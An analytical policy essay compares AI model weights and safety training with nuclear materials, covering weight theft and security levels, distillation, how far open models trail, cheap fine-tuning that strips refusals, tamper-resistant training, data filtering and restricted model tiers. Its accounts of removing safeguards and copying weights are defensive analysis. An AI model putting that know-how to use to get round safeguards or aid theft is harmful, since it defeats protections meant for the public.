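The delay would be shorter if the developer bought more chips or copied the leader's weights, and longer if the best new methods work only in very large runs. Even the longest delay in the table is much shorter than the 19 years Iran needed to get its centrifuges working.

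The leaders would meanwhile have moved on to larger runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. As long as larger runs keep producing better models, the most capable models will come from a few companies that governments can supervise. That concentration matters most if the danger comes from having the best model. If a model of some fixed ability is enough to help someone make a pathogen, better models elsewhere reduce the danger only if their owners have used them to build defences.

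Barnett argues that governments that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would also have to restrict research into more efficient training, since such progress is almost impossible to reverse. So far, fairly few people can advance the frontier, which would make a secret programme harder to staff unnoticed, but this advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves. A similar attempt to keep centrifuge research secret began around 1960 and lasted only about fifteen years, until Khan's theft.

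## Model weights compared with separated plutonium

Anyone who copies a finished model's weights can skip the training run, much as a state that obtains separated plutonium can skip the reactor and the reprocessing plant. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites reports that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), or less than $7 per million words. Besides the weights, a thief needs only chips and the model's architecture, the structure its developers chose before training, and may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

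So weights, like plutonium, are the product worth guarding. In most other respects the two are very different.

| Property | Separated plutonium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Metal or powder, measured in kilograms | A file, terabytes in size for the largest models |
| Supply | Each kilogram takes time in a reactor, then reprocessing | One training run, then any number of identical copies |
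| Owner's stock after a theft | Smaller | Unchanged |
| Signature | Radiation | None |
| Use | A weapon uses it up | The same file can run any number of times |
| What the holder still needs | The rest of the weapon | Chips and the architecture |
| Ageing | Half of the plutonium-239 is left after 24,000 years | The file still works, but newer models overtake it within months |
| Recovery | The owner can take it back and weigh it | Nobody can show that no other copy exists |

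### Why counting does not work

IAEA accounting works because stealing plutonium leaves less of it in the store. If someone takes 8 kilograms from a store of 100, an accurate measurement will find 92, and if measurement error hides the loss, better instruments might reveal it. Copying a model leaves the original file in place, so the company's records still match its servers however many copies have been made. Measuring what the company holds more accurately would not reveal the copying.

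An inspector who has seen all 100 kilograms of plutonium in one store knows that none of it is in another country, but finding a model in one data centre doesn't rule out copies elsewhere. For the same reason, nobody can convincingly give back a stolen model. If Iran shipped its enriched uranium abroad, inspectors could weigh what arrived, whereas a thief could delete a model in front of them and still have another copy.

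That leaves custody (keeping the copies on known machines) and access control (limiting which people and programs can read them). At Japan's Rokkasho plant, cameras and seals are meant to make up for uncertainty in the plutonium accounts, whereas protecting weights would depend entirely on the equivalent measures.

The size of the file helps. RAND expects it to make theft easier to monitor or prevent, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits:

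Time to copy = 16,000,000,000,000 bits / speed of the connection

Copying the weights takes about four and a half hours at a billion bits per second. If the company limits traffic leaving the servers to a million bits per second, copying takes about six months, and the servers can still send customers roughly 20,000 words a second. The limit does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

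Inspectors could still count chips, which also limit how many copies of a stolen model a thief can run at once.

### Theft and the five security levels

RAND's 2024 study set out five security levels for weights, each matched to a stronger kind of attacker than the last. The study identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and considers attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart explains that a company at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 can stop cybercrime syndicates or disloyal insiders, and level 5 is for a company that a state has made a priority target.

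Companies do not publish their ratings. Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3, according to the summary of that report in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

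Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at level 3, according to Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Outsiders cannot check the assessments, but the rating is easier to believe because Anthropic reportedly acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or the more advanced state hackers.

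Rosen said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and giving fewer employees access. All of this could slow the development of new models. Owners of plutonium seldom face this tradeoff. Britain's 117 tonnes can sit in a store for decades, and the fewer people who go near it the better. But a model earns money only while servers are running it for customers, and researchers need to work with it to build the next one.

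The conflict is less severe than it sounds, because hardly anyone who uses a model needs to read the whole file. RAND recommends interfaces that let people use the weights without being able to copy them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to help by sharing classified threat assessments and expertise.

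Protecting a model's weights does not protect the knowledge of how to make them. A company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but its techniques are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and can leak in a casual conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to these techniques and finds that protecting them at the two highest levels would change how a company works and might be impossible without government help.

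Hatz describes Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spying defeated the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. The Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium after it had the secrets. A spy who copied a model's weights would have the equivalent of the plutonium and some of the secrets, because weights can reveal techniques used to make them.

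### Open release

A developer can also publish its weights for anyone to download. RAND points out that securing particular copies then no longer has any value. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer has lost control by that point, and export controls have to act on something else.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. If the developer later finds a dangerous ability in the model, it can take down its own copy, but the copies others have downloaded will still work. Leaks have the same effect. RAND knows of at least one leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second, and cites press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

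Like published model weights, the published chemistry of reprocessing can't be taken back, but a country that read the papers still needed spent fuel and a heavily shielded plant, whereas someone who downloads a model has the finished product. A nuclear supplier that refuses a sale also keeps at least some influence even if a competitor makes the sale, because the competitor has to build and deliver each plant. Once one AI developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run it, and other developers can no longer limit access to models of that ability by withholding their own.

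### Distillation

A rival can obtain some of a model's ability without seeing its weights through distillation, which involves sending the model many questions and training another model on the answers. Nuclear power has no counterpart to this, because a country can buy a reactor's electricity for fifty years without learning anything about how to enrich uranium.

An online AI service resembles a black-box enrichment plant, whose host receives enriched uranium but not the centrifuge design. The design can stay secret because enriched uranium doesn't reveal how to build a centrifuge. A model's answers do reveal something about the model, so a company that sells them also supplies material for training a competing model.

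Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) treats illicit distillation as one of seven areas of harm, alongside cyber operations and biological misuse. It describes selected cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The only case involving Anthropic's most capable models was distillation.

Distillation is a weaker threat than theft in two ways. The rival has to pay for its own training, and the resulting imitation may be poor at anything the rival didn't ask about. The supplier also sees every question and can cut off a suspicious customer, whereas a thief who has the file no longer needs the supplier. But businesses with a lot of ordinary work also send a lot of questions, so distillation can be hard to spot. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists further defences, including watermarks in a model's output and methods of identifying which model another one came from.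 These could help a company prove in court that a rival had copied its model, but the rival would still have the copied ability. A company can prevent distillation completely only by selling no answers, which defeats the purpose of building the model.

### How far open models trail

The value of guarding weights depends on how soon someone publishes an equally good model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

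Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI averaged the gap in overall capability over the early months of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones. Two other estimates cover only hacking ability: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI.

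| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

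The gap was nearly twice as large on private benchmark questions as on public ones, which developers can see and tune a model to. This suggests that the shortest estimates are too short. *What comes next with open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, puts the historical gap at 6 to 18 months.

All the measurements also leave out models that companies have built but not released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed two successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model and said it was using the stronger one heavily internally, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). A thief could therefore take a model further ahead of open models than any public comparison shows.

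### Whether a stock that ages in months needs plutonium's treatment

Plutonium stolen in 1995 would still make a bomb today, so its owners have to guard it more or less forever. By these estimates, most of the benefit of guarding a model's weights is gone within a year, because anyone can then download a model about as capable. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models had already made the debate over whether Anthropic should withhold its best hacking model moot.

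A few months' delay can still be useful. Anthropic gave that model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders at first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a comparable open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, arrived about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. They work for Anthropic and are defending its decision, and finding a vulnerability does not ensure that every user installs the repair. But without the delay, attackers would have had the same tool on the first day.

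A model also becomes outdated only relative to other models, so an ability that is dangerous in itself remains dangerous after better models appear. GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the leading models at hacking when Epoch AI tested it on security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

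The gap also depends on decisions that could change. It is short because a few companies, most of them Chinese, keep publishing models nearly as good as the best. If they stopped, a closed model would keep its lead for longer and guarding it would be worth more. Poor security would shorten that lead, because a thief who copied the newest weights the day they were finished would gain the whole gap at once, while a thief slowed to the six-month copying time calculated above would gain very little.

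The case for guarding weights is therefore strongest for the newest models, including unreleased ones, and for the first months after training, whereas the case for guarding plutonium does not expire. Once an equally capable model is free to download, guarding a model at level 5 would waste money unless the aim is to protect trade secrets.

### The case for open weights

No government wants everyone to have plutonium, but there are good reasons to want many people to have capable AI models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that nobody can recall a published model, yet also lists benefits. Users can run the model on their own machines without sending private data to a supplier, and adapt it to a particular task. Researchers can study its inner workings, including for safety work, without the developer's permission.

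Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, stresses independence. Most countries cannot train a leading model. According to research Gomes cites, only 39 host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. A ministry elsewhere can rent a foreign service, which the supplier or its government could cut off, or download a model and keep it. The same worry about supply leads some governments to want their own enrichment plants. A downloaded model addresses this worry better than a nuclear fuel bank does, because the model never runs out.

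Gomes also argues that restrictions may move risk instead of reducing it, because people who cannot get a model openly will turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools or suppliers in countries with weaker rules. The evidence is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips, and many companies suspect their employees of using banned AI tools, but neither fact shows that withholding a particular model's weights would increase the total harm. Gomes accepts that open weights' benefits cannot be separated from their dangers, and would rather put controls in the chips than restrict the models.

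Open weights would keep much of their value if developers delayed publishing them by six to twelve months, and the delay would give defenders time to prepare. A hospital that wants to keep its records private, for example, would lose little, because it can usually manage with last year's best model. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year or less.

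A rule that only the current leading developers may hold the newest models would do more harm to a country or company that wants to compete with them, since it would always be working with older models. Hatz writes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The rule for AI would be open to the same objection, and the Chinese companies that now publish their newest models would have little reason to accept it.

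## Fine-tuning compared with reprocessing

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer usually trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. A nuclear supplier runs a similar risk when it sells reactor fuel to a customer who could reprocess it after use. In both cases the supplier shares something it has judged safe, and the recipient can process it to recover what the supplier meant to withhold. Refusals restrict access to a dangerous capability but leave it in the model, just as the radiation of spent fuel keeps people away from the plutonium without removing it.

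### Why the ability survives refusal training

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Refusal training comes later, uses far less data, and rewards the model for declining certain requests rather than for forgetting how to answer them. Developers also have a reason to leave the knowledge in place, since a model that knew nothing about poisons would be of little use to a toxicologist.

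Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, studied this with harmless subjects. They trained two copies of a small open model to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 in the test. But when they tested the same facts with lists of possible answers, the models picked the right answer 91 percent of the time if it was listed, compared with 96 percent for the original model. This is only suggestive, because the even smaller model that wrote the lists could guess the answers about as well.

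OpenAI has firmer evidence from its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero and found that it could keep its general abilities.

### What removal costs

The published costs of removing a model's refusal training are very low. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed it from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 2023 Meta model, for less than $200 of computing. Gomes cites a study that did the same to a closed OpenAI model for less than 20 cents, using the company's own fine-tuning service. Gomes also cites a 2025 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that removal can take minutes.

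Newer models have not proved much more durable. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in their review of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that even the best refusal training has consistently failed within dozens of steps (small updates to the weights) of hostile fine-tuning. They add that people have already made thousands of open text models with the refusals disabled. Someone who wants such a model may therefore not need to train anything.

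Refusals can also weaken by accident, since fine-tuning a model on harmless data sometimes erodes them. Nobody reprocesses spent fuel by accident.

| | Reprocessing spent fuel | Removing a model's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A shielded industrial plant with remote handling | A modest number of chips, which anyone can rent |
| Time | One to three months to finished weapon parts, if the plant already exists | Minutes, in published tests |
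| Outside signs | Krypton-85 in the air, and fuel missing from the accounts | None |
| Repetition | Every batch of fuel needs processing | One person can do it once and share the result |
| Product | Material for a weapon | The same model, now willing to use what it knows |

Physics Today (1978) called the radioactivity of spent fuel "the greatest technical barrier" to diverting its plutonium. An AI model's refusals are a much weaker barrier, and removing them by fine-tuning uses too little power for outsiders to notice.

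The law may also fail to cover fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's legal duties only if the change is significant. Gomes points out that removing refusals takes too little computing to count as significant. A developer that keeps its weights and sells fine-tuning as a service is better placed to prevent this, because it can inspect customers' training data and cut them off.

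### Where the comparison exaggerates the danger

Separated plutonium is weapon material no matter who holds it, but the danger of a model without refusals is limited by the knowledge it contains. Removing the refusals from a weak model is like reprocessing fuel that has never been in a reactor, which yields no plutonium because the fuel contains none.

Even a knowledgeable model can only provide information and, if someone connects it to software tools, act on a computer. A person who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the American company Reflection ran for its open-weight model Beam. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan a laboratory project with a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a more capable open model. Nine of the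 Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero.

That is mildly reassuring about novices, but it is little evidence about people with training. One Kimi user also scored far above everyone else. If the version of Beam in the trial still had its refusals, a version without them might have helped more.

How much harm fine-tuning could do depends on the model, and a developer can try to measure that harm before publishing the model. A nuclear supplier has less need for such a test because it can calculate how much plutonium a reactor's spent fuel will contain.

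### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that this measures only the released version, while a determined attacker would use a modified one. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore modified the model as an attacker would. This is comparable to a nuclear supplier reprocessing a sample of its fuel before deciding whether to sell it.

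The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they trained one version of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

They compared these with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", its label for a model that could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals.

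| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Substantial gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Little or none |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the rest | Equal or worse |
| Compared with open models | Generally the most capable, by a small margin | Not compared |

In outside tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the biology version did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. In the hacking tests, the original gpt-oss never refused, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Its failures mostly came from poor general skills, such as managing time and using tools. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

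OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss adds at most slightly to the biological abilities of open models. Their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But it may understate what an attacker could get out of gpt-oss, because the researchers' training data was limited and their software tools were simple.

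A larger problem is that new models are judged against existing open models. If every developer releases a model slightly more capable than the last, the whole series could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a big step. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers should also consider the absolute risk. Open models have improved quickly since then, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show, so the weak hacking results of 2025 do not show how well current models can hack.

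### Tests by other developers

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open model except gpt-oss whose developer had reported tests of hostile fine-tuning before release, though their review predates the release of Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released Inkling on 15 July 2026 (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company accepts that refusals are not a durable protection for an open model, and says it fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to assess this. NVIDIA's developer page, *thinkingmachines inkling*, describes the aim as estimating the abilities that remain once the refusals are suppressed.

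Thinking Machines Lab also brought in outside testers, who reported no abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond that of existing open models. In some areas, they instead reported that protections were not meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models. The second finding is much less reassuring, because people can remove the refusals of those models too.

Reflection also judged Beam against comparable open models and rated its effect on four kinds of severe risk as "Limited". For biological weapons, it cited tests of knowledge, multi-step tasks and refusals, the trial with novices, and an outside evaluation. Beam scored 61 percent on one test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, which was narrowly the highest of 13 open models and about twice the reference score for human experts. Beam declined or redirected 89 percent of harmful requests in Reflection's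 own refusal tests.

The knowledge score gives a rough minimum for what a modified Beam could do, since fine-tuning that removes refusals need not remove knowledge. The refusal score is almost no guide to how a modified Beam would behave, because an attacker can strip refusals cheaply. Proud and Fram, who work for Reflection, start their own study from that fact.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would require worst-case fine-tuning tests before any open release, on the grounds that a developer has to consider every version others could make from its model. This requirement seems right for any model near a dangerous level of ability, and the tests cost little compared with training the model. Even OpenAI's hypothetical attacker, with millions of dollars to spend, could not afford to train a gpt-oss model from scratch.

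### Training refusals to last

Tamper-resistant training is meant to preserve a model's refusals, or its lack of knowledge about a subject, when someone fine-tunes it. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's protections, so the realistic aim is to make removing them burdensome.

Developers of these methods often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of model, the longest resistance Casper and colleagues know of is several hundred training steps. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a step can use several examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also gives several hundred steps, but it cites earlier research and so is not independent evidence. Models that resist longer tend to lose general knowledge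 and fluency.

Critics have several objections to how inventors test their methods:

- Most tests cover a narrow range of attacks, often the ones the inventors trained the model to resist.
- Small changes in how an attacker fine-tunes the model can decide whether the protection holds.
- Researchers measure resistance in different units, including steps, examples and computing, which makes methods hard to compare.
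- Developers often publish a model's numbers in rounded form. Proud and Fram found that rounding can erase small changes to the weights, so tests on the unrounded copy may misjudge the published one.

Proud and Fram also give an example of the first problem. They trained three models to withstand one kind of tampering. Under that attack, these models still refused at least 89 percent of the time, while three ordinary models stopped refusing altogether. Proud and Fram then tried a different attack, which by their first check could cut refusals to a fifth or less in all six models. An inventor who had run only the first test could have reported that the defense worked very well.

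They had no more success with removing an ability altogether. None of the methods they tried met all three requirements: removing the chosen ability, resisting attack and leaving neighbouring skills intact. In one experiment they removed a programming skill cleanly in all five attempts, but retraining on eight examples restored at least half of what each model had lost. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), far fewer than the leading open models, and they tested only harmless subjects. The results might differ for a larger model or a more specialised skill.

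Suppressing knowledge earlier, during pretraining, may work better. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical texts out of a model's training data and also suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. Restoring that knowledge then required more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone. The model had only 1 billion parameters, and medicine was a stand-in for more dangerous subjects.

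Whether a twentyfold increase would matter depends on what the attacker lacks. Casper and colleagues estimate that attacking even a model that resists thousands of steps may take only minutes and tens of dollars. If the cost were $50, a twentyfold increase would raise it to $1,000, which would deter few serious attackers. But good training text on a dangerous subject may be scarce, and finding 20 times as much could be harder than paying for the computing. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be.

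The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of such protections as a key gap in the evidence. Given the results so far, a developer should assume that someone will remove a model's refusals, and should decide whether to publish the model based on what it could do without them.

### The search for proliferation-resistant fuel

Nuclear engineers tried something similar in the late 1970s, when they looked for a fuel cycle that would resist misuse by its owner. President Carter's international review examined possible designs. According to the NRC, one proposal was to develop fuel cycles free of weapons-grade material for use in countries without nuclear weapons. The US Department of Energy reported that the American contribution alone consisted of more than 50 studies by seven national laboratories, 13 research organisations, ten companies and five universities.

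Civex, one of the best-known ideas, was a form of reprocessing that would never produce pure plutonium. The plant would leave the plutonium mixed with uranium and some of the fission products, so that the mixture stayed too radioactive to handle easily. *CIVEX Fuel Cycle*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, argued that because the protection was part of the process itself, it would be "technologically impossible to make a series of simple adjustments" to get around it. Advocates of tamper-resistant training similarly hope to make protection so integral to a model that nobody can easily remove it.

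The American studies, as quoted in an NRC staff paper, found that ordinary reactors whose spent fuel was stored with the plutonium still in it resisted proliferation better than any fuel cycle involving highly enriched uranium or pure plutonium. They also found that recycling systems would be vulnerable to a wide range of threats.

Critics have objected that later proposals to keep plutonium mixed with other materials hinder thieves more than the state that owns the plant. Tamper-resistant training has the same limitation. It may stop a casual user, but a capable attacker who holds the weights can keep trying in private until something works.

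Modest resistance also helps less in AI. A state that wanted pure plutonium from a Civex plant would have to alter the plant or build another, and inspectors might notice in time for other governments to react. Nobody inspects the computers of people who download a model, and the first person to defeat its protections can publish the result. Leaving the plutonium in the fuel works because most countries with reactors have no reprocessing plant, whereas anyone able to run an open model can probably get the computing power to fine-tune it.

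## Withholding dangerous skills while sharing the rest of a model

Fine-tuning can undo refusal training because the dangerous ability is still in the weights. A developer could instead try to build a model that never acquires the ability, or keep the weights private and choose which customers may use the ability. Either way, the developer withholds a skill, whereas nuclear suppliers withhold a stage of production.

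### Leaving knowledge out of training

A model learns facts from its training text, so filtering out text on a subject can keep the model from learning about it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology relevant to weapons, using harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

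Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from biology papers. They removed every flagged document from the main training text, about 8 percent of the total. For the text used at the end of training, they also used a small classifier with some of the models to restore flagged documents that were harmless. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

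On the harder of two biology tests, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated skills. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens of biology text. Protections added after training have lasted several hundred steps at best.

The financial barrier is still low. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than chips. The biology documents they used for their attack came from a research project that spent over $200,000 on its data and tests, and collecting truly dangerous material would probably take more expert work.

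Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well, so a user could make up for some of the missing knowledge by connecting the model to a search engine. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage can also read it without the model. That is reassuring about single facts, but less so about a capable model that could combine hundreds of papers. Adding a protection that scrambles the model's processing of the subject stopped the models from using the passages, but no defense the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

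The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering training data seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of documents, but can become willing to help with harmful requests without training on any particular text.

All this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other knowledge. Encouragingly, the filter had a stronger effect on larger models. In the largest, it slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in training compute.

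### One model with removable parts

A model trained on filtered data lacks the removed knowledge for every user, including virologists who need it. Training a second, unfiltered model would roughly double the cost. Developers have tried to save money by unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose a skill, but a little fine-tuning usually restores the skill.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose building the model in parts. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with a large shared core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Text about virology always updated the virology module and only sometimes the core, so most of the specialised knowledge collected in the module. A developer could switch that module on for a hospital laboratory and off for the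 public, or delete it before publishing the weights. Since each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run provides sixteen combinations.

The modular model kept and lost skills about as well as separately filtered models, which together took five times as much computing to train. It also resisted fine-tuning better than a model trained with unlearning. But the fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and the researchers expect a larger attack to recover some of the lost skills.

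The modules could be most useful where developers cannot label all their data. When half the training text had no label, a filtered model still learned as much about the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model does in 85 percent of its training. The figure for the modular model was 60 percent, which is an improvement, but such a model still knows a good deal about those subjects.

### Biological design tools and their data

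Some of the most useful AI models in biology are specialised. Protein models, for example, learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins and can predict how a mutation will affect one. Their developers usually publish the weights, and the models are small enough for many laboratories to train or modify. These models could also help someone design a more dangerous virus, so the developers of two well-known models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viral sequences out of the training data.

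Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the British government's AI Security Institute, tested this by training protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and others without viral proteins. The broadest filter removed about 5 percent of the sequences. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much for other proteins.

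Fine-tuning on the sequences missing from the training data restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The tests measured general skill with viral proteins, which is only a rough guide to how much a model would help someone cause harm.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that governments or developers may also need to control access to the models, or to the data. They found some support for controlling data, since a model trained without one family of viruses generally could not make up for the gap by training on others. Withholding the data on a few dangerous families might therefore be enough. This would resemble a trigger list, and most biological data could still be shared freely. But most of the relevant sequences are already public, so controls would be more effective for data that laboratories have yet to produce.

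### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can withhold an ability from users without removing it from the model. Since June 2026 Anthropic has sold its most capable models in pairs, one public and one restricted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current pair, which dates from 9 November, as the same underlying model at the same price. Fable is available to all users, while Mythos is limited to organisations that Anthropic has vetted for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

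Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 uses software that checks each request. Flagged requests about cybersecurity normally go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and those about biology go to Opus 5, according to the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Customers whose legitimate work is affected can apply to one of two verification programmes. The cybersecurity programme has had three levels of access since October, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and a security team can apply for the level its work requires. OpenAI also has a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which Anthropic includes in its comparison of hacking ability.

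The two Claude models are identical underneath, so their test scores give an idea of how much performance the public loses to the restrictions. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a wider gap for the previous pair on a programming test, with 55.8 percent for Fable and 60.9 for Mythos. Filters meant to stop hackers apparently also catch some ordinary programming.

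The restrictions leave the ability in the weights, as refusal training does. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5.2 would also have Mythos 5.2. In September Anthropic said that neither its own tests nor outside ones had found a critical way around Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters, but a thief would not need to get around them. Splitting access by customer therefore depends on guarding the weights, and Anthropic's security is reportedly at or just below the level needed to stop criminal groups. Modules like those Roland and colleagues tested would reduce this problem, because Anthropic could leave the dangerous parts off most of its servers.

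### The comparison with a black-box plant

Vetted access gives a customer the benefit without the know-how, much as a black-box enrichment plant does for its host. Anthropic's Claude Security goes further. It uses Mythos to scan a customer's software and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews, but the customer cannot give Mythos other tasks.

The two arrangements differ in who has physical control. A black-box plant stands on the host's territory, so a later government could seize it. An AI service runs on machines the supplier controls, which makes the supplier safer and the customer more dependent.

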